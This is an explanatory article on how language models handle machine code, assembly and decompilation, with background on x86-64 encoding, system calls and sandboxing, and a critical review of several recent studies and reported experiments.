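# Language models, machine code and the safe running of generated code

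## What machine code is and what a sandbox does

Machine code is the form of a program that a computer's processor executes. It consists of numbers stored in memory as bytes, which are groups of eight bits with values from 0 to 255. Each short sequence of bytes makes the processor do one small thing, such as copy a value, compare two values or continue from a different place in the program. People rarely write machine code themselves. They write source code in a language such as C or Python, and other programs translate it into machine code or carry it out step by step.

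Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include source code, and they write source code fluently. Whether they can also read and produce machine code matters to people who analyse software without having its source, and to anyone who runs code a model has written and wants to keep it from doing damage. The usual precaution is to run such code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach.

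### From source code to a running program

Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers. In C it might look like this:

```
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a >= b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

The word `int` declares a signed integer, a whole number that can be negative and takes up 32 bits on common systems. A processor cannot execute this source code, so a program called a compiler must first translate it into instructions the processor accepts. Each family of processors has its own set of these, called an instruction set. This example uses x86-64, which is common in desktop computers and servers. Most phones use ARM, and compiling the same C function for ARM produces different bytes.

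A compiler can output assembly, a readable text with roughly one line for each instruction, which an assembler then turns into machine code. According to Chong's Harvard lecture slides, *Lec02 Assembly*, most C compilers generate machine code directly, and assembly is mostly useful to people.

The bytes go into an object file, along with a record of the names that the code defines or needs. Large programs consist of many such files, and when code in one file calls `larger` in another, the address of `larger` is not yet known. A linker joins the object files, adds code from libraries and fills in the addresses. Barker's slides for a course at Bowdoin College diagram the whole process, from two C files through the compiler, assembler and linker to one executable file.

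When a user starts the program, a part of the operating system called the loader places the code and data from the executable file in memory, prepares whatever else the program needs, and passes control to the program's first instruction. The processor then repeatedly fetches bytes, decodes them, executes the instruction and moves to the next. It does not use the names `a`, `b` and `larger` or the type `int`.

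Code that runs directly on the processor, without an interpreter, is called native code. A Python program usually runs through an interpreter, which is itself native code and carries out each step of the program.

### Nine bytes and how to decode them

One possible translation of the function takes nine bytes. Programmers usually write bytes in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F, because two such digits cover exactly one byte:

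`89 F8 39 F7 7D 02 89 F0 C3`

These nine bytes form five instructions.

| Position | Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 F8 | `mov eax,edi` | copy the first number into eax |
| 2 | 39 F7 | `cmp edi,esi` | compare the first number with the second |
| 4 | 7D 02 | `jge +2` | if the first is greater or equal, skip the next two bytes |
| 6 | 89 F0 | `mov eax,esi` | copy the second number into eax |
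| 8 | C3 | `ret` | return to the code that called the function |

The names eax, edi and esi refer to registers, which Brown University's *Lecture 10* describes as small pieces of very fast memory inside the processor. The two numbers arrive in edi and esi because compilers follow an agreed convention, not because the hardware requires it. Harvard University's *Calling convention* gives the rules for x86-64 on Linux: the first argument goes in the register rdi, the second in rsi, and the result comes back in rax. These registers hold eight bytes each, and edi, esi and eax refer to their lower four bytes, which is all that a 32-bit integer needs. Windows uses a different convention, so a Windows program that called these nine bytes in its usual way would get back the larger of whatever two values edi and esi happened to contain.

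Suppose the inputs are 7 and 3. The first instruction puts 7 in eax. The comparison shows that 7 is at least 3, so the processor jumps to `ret` and the function returns 7. With 3 and 7, the first instruction puts 3 in eax. The processor does not jump, so the fourth instruction overwrites the 3 with 7 before the function returns.

The processor makes the comparison by subtracting one number from the other. It discards the result and keeps only a few one-bit flags, including a sign flag, set when the result is negative, and an overflow flag, set when the result does not fit. As Harvard University explains, `jge` jumps when these two flags are equal. It needs both because an overflow can give the result the wrong sign. For example, subtracting −2,000,000,000 from 2,000,000,000 should give four billion, but that is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so the result wraps round to a negative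 number. Both flags are then set, and `jge` correctly jumps.

Small changes to the bytes can have large effects. If 7C replaces 7D, the jump happens when the first number is less than the second, and the function returns the smaller number. If 73 replaces it, the processor treats both numbers as unsigned, so −1 becomes 4,294,967,295 and is treated as greater than 5. The C source specifies whether a number is signed, but in the machine code this information is preserved only in the choice of this one jump instruction.

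The instruction manual from Intel, the company that began the x86 family, lists 89 in its *MOV* entry as the code for copying from a register to a register or to memory. The next byte specifies the source and destination. In binary, F8 is 11 111 000. The leading 11 means that the destination is a register, the next three bits give the source, and the last three give the destination. Younis's lecture slides on assembly language list the three-bit codes as 000 for eax, 110 for esi and 111 for edi. So 89 F8 copies edi into eax, and 89 F0, whose second byte is 11 110 000, copies esi into eax. The comparison 39 F7 follows the same pattern.

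Assembly corresponds closely to bytes, but not one to one. The *MOV* entry also lists the code 8B, which swaps the roles of the two operands, so 8B C7 is an equally valid encoding of `mov eax,edi`. A compiler may also choose different instructions. Many compilers would replace the jump here with a conditional move, which copies a value only if the flags meet some condition. A test that compared a model's bytes with one reference answer would therefore reject some correct programs.

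No marker separates one instruction from the next. Instructions on x86-64 run from 1 to 15 bytes, according to West Chester University's *Machine language and debugging*, and the processor can determine the length of each only by decoding it. Starting at the wrong byte can therefore produce a different program. If execution began at the fourth byte of the example, the processor would decode F7 7D 02 as a single instruction, a signed division by a value in memory, instead of as the second half of a comparison followed by a jump.

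### Bytes, hexadecimal text and assembly

A language model processes and produces text in units called tokens. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and replaces each piece with a number. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare one may be several. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and repeats. The vocabulary usually reflects which strings are frequent in the training text, so a token can end partway through a byte or an instruction. For example, a tokenizer could split the string `89F839F7` into `89`, `F`, `839`, `F` and `7`, which puts the second digit of the byte `F8` in the same token as the whole of the next byte, `39`.

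This makes it important to specify what a model receives. It could receive the bytes themselves, nine values between 0 and 255. An ordinary chat interface cannot carry them unchanged, because it expects text, usually encoded as UTF-8, and the values F8 and F7 never occur in valid UTF-8. To receive raw bytes, a model needs an input format that can represent them, such as one with a token for each of the 256 possible values.

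Writing the bytes as hexadecimal text avoids this problem. The nine bytes become 26 characters, including spaces, which any chat model can read. The conversion loses no information, but the model still has to find where each instruction starts, identify what 89 and 39 stand for, and interpret the individual bits of F8 and F7.

When the model is given assembly, a disassembler has already done that work. A disassembler is a program that turns machine code back into assembly using only the sequence of bytes, as West Chester University explains. The model still has to work out what the five instructions do together. Disassembled code also contains less information than the assembly that a compiler prints. Brown University notes that labels, the names that mark places in the code, disappear when the assembler produces bytes, so a disassembler cannot recover them from the instructions alone.

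The same differences appear when a model writes code. In assembly it can put a label such as `done` in front of `ret` and write `jge done`, and the assembler counts the distance. A model that writes bytes has to count the distance itself. If it wrote 7D 01 where the function needs 7D 02, the jump would land in the middle of the fourth instruction, on F0 C3, which the processor rejects as invalid. The operating system would then normally stop the program. The function jumps only when the first number is greater than or equal to the second, so given 3 and 7 the faulty version would still return 7, and a single test might well miss the error.

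A model that can call a disassembler can convert bytes to assembly before answering questions about them, and a model that can call an assembler does not have to calculate jump distances itself. So it is hard to judge a claim that a model "can read machine code" without knowing whether the model was given bytes or assembly, and which tools it had.

### What a running program can reach

The nine-byte function changes only a few registers and flags, and its `ret` instruction takes the return address off the stack, which is part of the program's own memory. Longer computations, such as sorting a list, multiplying matrices or compressing a picture, also write to the program's memory, but they do not change any files on the disk.

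Two mechanisms limit what a running program can do. First, the operating system gives each program its own range of memory addresses. If a program tries to use an address it isn't allowed to use, the processor raises a fault and the operating system usually ends the program. Second, the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which instructions that control devices or rearrange memory do not work. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in the unrestricted mode, and it controls memory, files, devices and the network.

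A program that needs any of these must request it from the kernel through a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel. To open a file, a program puts the system call's number and arguments in registers and executes a special instruction that hands control to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the program is allowed to open the file, opens it or refuses, and returns control. Programs usually leave these steps to library functions, but they can also make system calls directly. On Linux, a Python script, a compiled C program and handwritten assembly all make much the same request to the kernel to open the same file.

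Our small function can find the larger number without a system call, but the program around it needs one to print the answer on the screen or save it. A sandbox that blocked every system call would therefore be of little use.

The rule that computation stays within a program's own memory has some exceptions. An endless loop takes processor time from other programs even if it opens no file. Programs can share a region of memory if the kernel has set one up for them. Researchers have also found processor flaws, such as Spectre, that let a program infer data outside its own memory. But to do most of the harm people worry about, such as deleting files or stealing passwords, generated code has to go through the kernel. By default, the kernel gives a program the permissions of the user who started it, so the program can read, change or delete whatever that user can.

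### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox narrows those permissions. One of the definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a restricted, controlled environment that prevents potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorized to use.

An older definition in the same entry, from 2000, covers a single application, usually without access to the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page. A definition from guidance on virtualization covers whole operating systems that share one machine. Because the definitions vary so widely, a reader can learn little about safety from the word "sandbox" alone. The reader also needs to know which files, network connections and system calls remain available inside it.

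A container is a group of processes (running programs) with its own view of the system. It may have its own files, process list and network addresses, so from inside it looks much like a separate computer. But it shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on, and programs inside the container normally make their system calls to that kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Programs inside it make system calls to that kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machine separate from the host. Containers generally start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, but they provide less separation between the code and the host's kernel.

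The nine bytes would return the same answer in either of these, or outside both. Anyone who runs code from a language model still faces two questions. How much can such models do with machine code, whether as raw bytes, hexadecimal text or assembly, and how much of that depends on tools? Does the form of the code change the risk of running it? A script and a string of bytes that both delete a file request the same operation from the kernel, but a person can check the script far more easily, and some safeguards work only on code in a particular form.

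## Reading raw bytes

To understand machine code, a reader first has to find where each instruction begins. This is easy on 64-bit ARM, because every instruction is four bytes long. On x86-64, instructions vary in length, so a language model given only the bytes has to decode them to find the boundaries, as the processor does.

### Starting one byte late

These six bytes form a complete function that returns the number 42:

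`B8 2A 00 00 00 C3`

The byte B8 means "put a constant in eax", and the constant takes up the next four bytes. x86 processors store numbers with the lowest byte first, so 2A 00 00 00 stands for hexadecimal 2A, which is 42. C3 is `ret`. A reader who starts at a later byte finds different instructions.

| Decoding starts at | Instructions |
|---|---|
| B8 | `mov eax,42`, then `ret` |
| 2A | `sub al,[rax]`, then `add [rax],al`, then `ret` |
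| the first 00 | `add [rax],al`, then `add bl,al`, then whatever follows the function |

The names al and bl refer to the lowest bytes of two registers, rax and rbx, and square brackets mean the processor uses the register's value as a memory address. In the second row, the byte that stood for 42 now stands for a subtraction, and the function reads from memory and writes to it. This will usually crash the program unless rax holds a permitted address.

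The first two readings agree again from C3 onward. *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* (2024) describes disassembly as self-repairing because a disassembler that misreads an instruction boundary often gets back to the correct boundaries after a few instructions. But recovery is not always quick. In the third row, C3 is read as the second half of an addition instruction, so the error carries over into the next function.

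The processor works out an instruction's length from its first few bytes. *Deep Learning-based Binary Analysis for Vulnerability Detection in x86-64 Machine Code* (2026) lists an instruction's fields. Up to four prefix bytes may come before the operation code. After it there may be a ModR/M byte, which selects registers and the way of addressing memory (the F8 in `89 F8` is one), and a SIB byte for more complicated addresses. Constants come last. A prefix can change the length of what follows. With 66 in front, B8 takes a two-byte constant instead of a four-byte one. With 48 in front, on x86-64, it takes an eight-byte constant, which would include the `ret` and the three bytes after it. In 32-bit code, 48 is a complete instruction that subtracts one from eax, so the reader also has to know whether the bytes came from a 32-bit or 64-bit program.

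Executable files also mix data with code. The word "Hello", stored as 48 65 6C 6C 6F, decodes without error into instructions for input and output. Decoding without error doesn't prove that the reader started in the right place or that the bytes were code.

Some programmers deliberately insert junk bytes that the processor jumps over, so that a disassembler working through the file in order misreads the instructions that follow. Software companies use such methods to protect their products, and malware authors use them to delay analysis.

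*Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* was an early attempt to use a language model against this. Its system, DisasLLM, uses a conventional disassembler to decode the bytes into assembly text. A language model trained for the task then receives only that text, not the bytes, and classifies whether an instruction was decoded correctly. This is plausible because wrong decodings often look odd in context. Each instruction in the second row of the table is valid, but few compilers would produce that sequence. On heavily obfuscated programs, *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* reports significantly better results than other disassembly methods. The training was essential, since Llama 3 and Codestral, two general models without it, classified almost every instruction as valid.

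That division of labour is still common. The survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) describes raw bytes as the lowest level of program data and often the starting point for disassembly. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues gave their models Ghidra, a program that disassembles and decompiles.

### Cutting bytes into tokens

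A chat model that receives bytes without such help usually receives them as hexadecimal text. The common program xxd groups bytes in pairs by default, so the function that returns 42 appears as `b82a 0000 00c3`. The last group joins the final byte of `mov` to `ret`. If the text has no spaces, a tokenizer could split it into `B82`, `A000`, `000C` and `3`, none of which matches an instruction. The tokenizer may split the same instruction differently elsewhere in the file, depending on the neighbouring bytes, so a model has to learn to recognise it across many ways of splitting it.

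*Binary BPE* (2025) argues that text tokenizers fail badly on executable files because their vocabularies fit human writing. Giving every byte its own token avoids their awkward splits, but a 100 KB file then takes 100,000 tokens, and many programs are far larger. Giving each distinct instruction its own token would shorten the sequence, but *Deep Learning-based Binary Analysis for Vulnerability Detection in x86-64 Machine Code* rejects this because the vocabulary would be enormous. The opcode B8 alone accounts for more than four billion instructions, because any four-byte constant can follow it.

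Byte pair encoding, which most text tokenizers also use, is a compromise. It starts with one token for each of the 256 byte values, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a collection of files into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent sequences become single tokens, while rare bytes remain separate. Because the method considers only frequency, a token can still end in the middle of an instruction.

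### A language model with its own byte tokens

Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Large Byte Model*, applied this method at the security company CrowdStrike. They obtained 5,120 byte tokens from about 10 GB of executable files, half malicious and half benign. Some of these tokens stand for runs of zeros and others for whole instructions. One covers `push ebp` followed by `mov ebp,esp`, the two instructions that begin many 32-bit functions. On average, the tokenizer uses about 51 tokens per 100 bytes of a benign file and 57 per 100 bytes of a malicious one.

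The researchers added the new tokens to two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models kept their ordinary vocabulary, and special markers show where a run of bytes starts and ends, so an analyst can ask a question in English and attach part of a program.

In the first stage of training, the models learned to predict the next byte token in real executables, as language models learn to predict text. The researchers mixed in ordinary language and programming exercises so that the models could still use English. In the second stage, the models learned from instructions and answers about particular pieces of code, such as whether a file was malicious.

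The answers came from two sources. For 631,759 real files, the researchers used radare2, a program for analysing software, to extract each file's properties and the bytes of its executable sections. They used templates to turn the properties and other records, such as the name of the malware family, into sentences. They also compiled 44 open-source projects and matched lines of C to the bytes they produced. Another language model used the C and the assembly to describe each piece in English. This gave about 3.2 million further examples. The Llama version scored 89% at telling malicious files from benign ones with these examples, and 71% without them.

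The table compares the two finished models with Llama-3.1-8B before this training and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that had no special training for the task.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Mistral-7B, trained | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File type and architecture | 3% | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| Malicious or benign (F1) | 8% | 89% | 82% | 77% |
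| Malware family | 0% | 69% | 62% | 50% |
| Odd instruction out | 30% | 28% | 41% | not tested |

F1 is a score that falls when a model misses malicious files or raises false alarms. The paper's abstract gives scores from 69% for malware family to 98% for architecture, but these are the best results of two different models.

The abstract also claims that language models cannot process raw bytes and answer questions about them. This is true of the input format of ordinary chat models, but as a claim about ability it conflicts with the paper's own comparison. Among general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right malware family for half of the samples, Nemotron 3 Super for 49% and Llama 4 Maverick for 48%. Nemotron scored 81% on file type, higher than Claude.

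The comparison with general models has limits. Störtz and colleagues tested them on 400 samples, half malware and half benign, from a test set of 126,352 files. They marked answers on file type and maliciousness leniently, so that models would not lose credit for their wording, and a malware analyst judged the family names by hand. If only the 200 malicious samples counted for the family question, chance variation could move a score of 50% by about seven points either way, which is too little to explain the 19-point gap between Claude and the Llama version. So specialised training improved results, but from a much higher starting point than the abstract implies.

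Another experiment was meant to show that the byte tokens were necessary. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on bytes using its ordinary text tokenizer, and it reached only 39% on file type and 3% on malware family. But they adjusted only 115 million of the model's roughly eight billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens, compared with about 403 billion for the full version. The tokenizer, the lighter training, or both could explain the poor result.

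### What the scores measure

A model can identify a file without understanding any of its instructions. Executable files begin with a header that records the file's format and the type of processor it runs on. Windows programs, for example, start with the bytes 4D 5A. Many executable files also contain readable text, such as error messages, web addresses and the names of functions.

The paper's sample answers show how much the general models could gain from readable text in the files. Asked for basic information about one file, Claude gave the file's internal name and version number. It identified another as the malware Agent Tesla, as the trained model did, and supported its account of the file's behaviour with function names such as `kbHook_KeyDown` and `Sendwebcam_Tick`. A model that finds `Sendwebcam_Tick` can guess, without decoding anything, that the program uses the webcam. Agent Tesla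 is also a .NET program. Such programs consist mostly of code for Microsoft's .NET runtime, which translates it into machine code only when the program starts, so recognising one is weak evidence of a model's ability to read x86 instructions.

The trained models are less likely to have used the header, because their data came from the executable sections. They could still have used text, since .NET files usually store their function names in the same section as the code. They could also have used the dataset's imbalance. About 82% of the files are Windows programs and nearly 99% are 32-bit, so a model that always answered "32-bit Windows" would be right about four times in five. The paper reports a weighted accuracy without explaining the weights, so it is unclear how much credit such a guess would earn.

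Members of a malware family often share large amounts of code, and Störtz and colleagues found that the models did better on families with more examples in the training data. They estimate that a family needs at least a few hundred examples. This suggests that the models recognise byte sequences they have seen before. The paper does not mention removing near-copies of the training files from the test set, which would have helped to separate recognition from a more general skill. Recognition is useful to an analyst sorting thousands of files, but it may not work on a program unlike any in the training data.

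Only one of the tests dealt directly with the meaning of instructions. The researchers gave the model a set of instructions as bytes, all but one from the same class, such as comparisons or jumps. They compared the lists of numbers the model uses to represent the instructions, and counted the instruction whose list was furthest from the others as the model's choice. The Mistral version picked the odd one out 41% of the time and the Llama version 28%. The paper puts chance at 25%, because the note under its results describes a choice among four, but its main text describes five instructions, which would put chance at 20%. The paper also doesn't give the number of questions, so a reader can't tell whether 28% is better than guessing. Before any training on bytes, the Llama model had scored 30%.

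This is weak evidence that the Llama version groups instructions by meaning, but it doesn't prove that the model fails to do so, because the test compares isolated instructions and doesn't include any questions to the model about them. The researchers suggest that a shorter context, the amount of text a model can process at once, makes this low-level knowledge easier to learn. The Mistral version had a shorter context than the Llama version.

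Another test also suggests that the models learned something about code. The researchers damaged working programs, either by swapping neighbouring instructions or by replacing the bytes that specify an operation or its registers. They then measured how well each model predicted the damaged and undamaged bytes. Before training, the models predicted both about equally well. Afterwards they predicted the undamaged bytes much better, especially the Llama version. So the models had learned what normal machine code looks like. This may not require knowing what the code does, just as a person can notice a misspelling in a language they barely speak.

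The researchers also excluded 64-bit files, which are often larger, from the real-world data, although most current desktop software is 64-bit. They excluded packed files too, which store their code in compressed or encrypted form and unpack it when they run. Malware authors often pack their programs because the stored bytes then reveal little about the code. The reported scores therefore apply to an easier set of files than analysts meet in practice. CrowdStrike has given the system to a limited number of its own analysts, but the paper reports no independent test.

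### General models and hexadecimal text

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer general models appear to do considerably more with hexadecimal text. George Xenos and Sotiris Giannopoulos tested one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for their paper *Programming in the Machine Code Space*. According to *Niente sorgenti né disassembler*, an Italian news report on ilsoftware.it, they gave the model whole programs as printed by xxd. It could not run commands, open other files or revise its first answer. The programs were all 70 KB or smaller because hexadecimal text uses so many tokens.

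One of them was `ministat`, a small statistics program from the FreeBSD operating system. The model worked out its command-line options and found an anomaly that now has an entry in FreeBSD's bug tracker. The model also correctly identified a 4,608-byte Windows malware file as a loader, a program that fetches code from elsewhere and runs it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached a similar conclusion but made more mistakes about which Windows functions the file used.

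These results go further than naming a file's type, but the same doubts apply to some of them. Command-line programs usually contain a help message that lists their options, and xxd by default prints any readable text in a column beside the bytes. The source code of `ministat` is public, so the model may have met it in training. Finding the bug is harder to explain in this way, unless the model recognised the program and found the error from its memory of the source. A stronger test would use enough unpublished programs, with all readable text removed, to give an error rate.

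Another example is a utility for the Apple II home computer that Mark Russinovich, now a senior executive at Microsoft, published in a magazine in 1986. It was printed as hexadecimal with no source code, and it let BASIC programs jump to a line whose number they had calculated. According to FOSS Force's *AI is Open Source's Big Moment. Is it Ready?* (2026), he gave the listing to a language model, which reconstructed the logic, added labels and comments, and found a bug. After searching for a line, the program did not check the flag that shows whether the search had succeeded. Slashdot's *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The Apple II's processor, the 6502, has instructions of only one to three bytes, so its code is easier to divide into instructions than x86-64 code. This is also a single success, chosen by the person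 who reported it.

In a similar experiment that went wrong, the programmer Simon Willison gave Claude the 39,731-byte file of Turbo Pascal 3.02, a programming tool from the 1980s, and asked for an annotated listing of its code. Claude could run its own programs as well as read the file. Willison (2026) writes in *Turbo Pascal 3.02A, deconstructed* that the listing looked convincing, and that GPT-5.4 found no obvious inventions when he asked it to check. Then a reader who knew assembly noticed code that no competent programmer would have written. The reader searched the file for B0 E8, the bytes that one of the listed instructions would need, and did not find them.

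When Willison passed on the criticism, Claude agreed and estimated that roughly half of the file was invented. The missing bytes are better evidence than that estimate, which also came from a model. Anyone can repeat this kind of check on a short program by running a disassembler on the original file and comparing its output with the model's listing, address by address. The comparison shows whether the listed instructions exist, but it cannot confirm the model's explanation of their purpose.

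## Reading assembly and recovering source code

After a disassembler turns a program's bytes into assembly, an analyst may want a model to explain the code or write source code that does the same thing. The assembly lacks much of what was in the original source, so the model can deduce some of the missing information and has to guess the rest.

### What compilation discards

This C function adds up the value of the goods in a stock list:

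```
struct item { int price; int count; };

int total(struct item *list, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += list[i].price * list[i].count;
    return sum;
}
```

The `struct` groups two integers, a price and a count, into one record. `list` holds the memory address of the first record, and `n` is the number of records. An optimising compiler, which rearranges the program to run faster, could produce the following instructions. The numbers on the left are positions in bytes.

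```
 0   xor    eax,eax
 2   test   esi,esi
 4   jle    30
 6   movsxd rsi,esi
 9   lea    rcx,[rdi+rsi*8]
13   mov    edx,[rdi]
15   imul   edx,[rdi+4]
19   add    eax,edx
21   add    rdi,8
25   cmp    rdi,rcx
28   jne    13
30   ret
```

The first instruction sets eax to zero, and the next two jump to the end if `n` is zero or negative. Each record is eight bytes long, and the instructions at 6 and 9 calculate the address just after the last one. The loop at 13 to 28 reads a four-byte number, multiplies it by the one that follows, adds the product to eax and moves on by eight bytes, until it reaches the end of the list.

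None of the names survived. *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) lists variable names, comments and the programmer's own data types among the things compilation removes. Here, the only trace of the record type is the distances 4 and 8. The counter `i` is gone because the compiler tracks an address instead of counting.

A model can deduce that the function multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, and that `n` is signed, because `jle` is a jump for signed numbers. It can't tell whether the prices are signed, because the 32-bit result is the same either way. Nothing in the code shows that they are prices rather than, for example, the widths of rectangles being multiplied by their heights.

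The optimisation level, which usually runs from `-O0` (none) to `-O3`, determines how much the compiler rearranges the code. At `-O0` a compiler typically gives each variable, including `i`, its own place in memory and follows the C line by line. At higher levels it keeps variables in registers or removes them, replaces branches with conditional moves, and repeats the body of a loop to save jumps. It may also copy a short function into the places that call it, so that the function no longer exists as separate code.

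### Explaining a function in words

Describing what a function does is the loosest task, because no program can check the answer. In *BinMetric*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions they collected from 20 open-source C projects, including the database SQLite and the encryption library OpenSSL. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 did best overall, so the results describe an early generation of models.

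For 250 of the questions, the model had to summarise a function from C-like pseudocode rather than assembly. IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler and decompiler, had already recovered the loops and expressions when it produced the pseudocode. ChatGPT wrote the reference summaries from the original source code, and people reviewed them. Shang and colleagues measured how many words each answer shared with the reference, and the best model averaged 33 out of 100 over three such measures. The score is hard to interpret, because a correct summary in different words can score lower than a wrong one that mentions "buffer" and "length" in the right places.

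In another *BinMetric* task, models read a function's pseudocode and chose its type from a list, with options such as sorting, hashing and encryption. GPT-4 classified 84% of the 80 functions correctly, and the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 classified 15% correctly. All the models were given pseudocode from IDA Pro's decompiler, so the gap in scores comes from the models themselves, but the 84% reflects GPT-4 and the decompiler together.

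A model can suggest names for functions that IDA Pro labels only with a placeholder such as `sub_5F57E`. When the models had to propose a name, parameters and a return type, the best one scored 28 out of 100 for similarity to the original, while IDA Pro's own output scored 10. The models did much worse when they had to reconstruct a function call from the calling code alone, which shows which values go into the function but not what it does with them. GPT-4 scored 9.6 and IDA Pro 8.5 on this task, and Shang and colleagues found few of GPT-4's answers useful.

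Another way to judge explanations is by whether they help people. Lea and colleagues tried this with students on a malware analysis course, who had three hours to work out the purpose of a suspicious program. In the scenario, a government had outlawed all mention of small mammals. The program, which the researchers had written, planted squirrel pictures and web addresses on a computer to incriminate its user.

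Every student received the disassembled program in IDA Pro. One group also had comments and a chat assistant from REx86, a model with seven billion parameters that Lea and colleagues had trained further on x86 assembly. Another group had the same help from the original model, and a control group had no AI. With REx86, 53% of students identified the program's purpose, compared with 31% with the original model and 33% without AI.

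These percentages fit 8 students out of 15, 5 out of 16 and 3 out of 9, and neither difference is statistically significant. The REx86 group reported understanding individual lines better than the group with the original model (p = 0.031), but this is the students' own impression. Lea and colleagues also left out 17 students who had done poorly on earlier assignments. The study is too small to show whether the comments helped students solve the task.

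### Decompiling to C

Decompilation recovers source code, such as C, from a compiled program. Unlike a summary, the recovered code can be compiled and run, but some studies only compare its text with the original source.

The stock-list function shows why this is a weak measure. A decompiler, human or machine, might produce the following:

```
int f(int *p, int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++, p += 2)
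        s += p[0] * p[1];
    return s;
}
```

Given the same list in memory, this function returns the same result as `total`, although the two have few words in common. Replacing the `*` in the original with a `+` changes only one character but makes the function wrong for almost any list, so a comparison of the texts would rate the wrong version as closer to the original than the correct one.

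*Asm2SrcEval* (Hamedi, Jelodar and colleagues, 2025) relied on comparisons of this sort to evaluate how well five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters translated about 700 pieces of assembly into C++. One measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The smallest model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, scored highest on ROUGE-L, with 0.47 out of 1. According to the paper's discussion, the two largest models did best, but its table contradicts this, since one of them, Mistral-7B, came last on two of the four similarity measures. Because the study did not compile or run the C++, neither ranking shows which model an analyst should use.

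For decompilation, *BinMetric* uses a more elaborate measure called CodeBLEU, which also compares the code's structure and data flow. GPT-4 scored highest, with 26 out of 100, and DeepSeek-7B lowest, with 17. Llama 2, which had identified the type of algorithm correctly only 15% of the time, scored 24.7. The largest version of LLM4Decompile, a 2024 family of models trained specifically for decompilation, scored 24.5. CodeBLEU is probably missing most of what matters in decompilation, since it barely distinguishes these two models.

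Researchers now often use two stricter measures. Re-compilability is the share of outputs that compile without errors. Re-executability is the share that also pass tests, which run the recovered code on chosen inputs and check the results. The two can differ greatly. *OASIF* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for four small open models on HumanEval-Decompile, a set of 164 short programs from the LLM4Decompile project. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 80% of the outputs compiled but only 7% passed the tests. With the other three models, 3% to 4% passed.

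Passing the tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, because they may differ on an input that no test uses. But a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, whatever its text looks like.

### Lifting to a compiler's intermediate language

Most compilers first translate C into an intermediate language, improve the program in that form, and then generate instructions for a particular processor. Lifting translates compiled code back into the intermediate language. Existing tools can then analyze the result, or a compiler can turn it into a program for a different processor.

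The intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, is stricter than C. Every value has an explicit type, and each name receives its value in exactly one place. Where two branches of a program meet, a special instruction must list the value that comes from each branch. LLVM's verifier rejects code that breaks these rules, so a model's output may capture a function's logic correctly and still be rejected.

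In *ATLAS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 164 programs of HumanEval-Decompile and on 500 from MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. They compiled every program at four optimisation levels for x86-64, ARM64 and RISC-V, and disassembled the results. They then compared five general-purpose models with two conventional lifters, RetDec and MCTOLL, which follow hand-written rules. The table gives the x86-64 results for HumanEval-Decompile. The last row shows the researchers' own system, also called ATLAS, which combines Gemini-3 with several tools.

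| Method | Passes tests, `-O0` | `-O1` | `-O2` | `-O3` | Compiles, `-O3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTOLL | 77.0% | 62.1% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 62.8% |
| RetDec | 55.5% | 48.2% | 39.6% | 37.8% | 91.5% |
| Gemini-3 | 33.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.2% | 9.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 16.2% | 9.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
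| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| ATLAS | 96.3% | 95.1% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 98.8% |

Without tools, every model did worse than both conventional lifters at every optimisation level. Optimisation made the task harder for nearly all the models, with most of the drop in performance between `-O0` and `-O2`. For functions of more than 60 instructions, re-executability fell below 9% for all the general models except Gemini-3, which scored 31%.

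The models' low scores reflect trouble with the rules of LLVM's language as well as failures to understand assembly. The rules accounted for a good part of Gemini-3's trouble. Averaged over the four levels, only 46% of its outputs compiled, but about two thirds of those that did passed the tests, compared with about half for RetDec and 86% for MCTOLL. The comparison is rough, because the functions that Gemini-3 managed to write in valid form may have been the easier ones.

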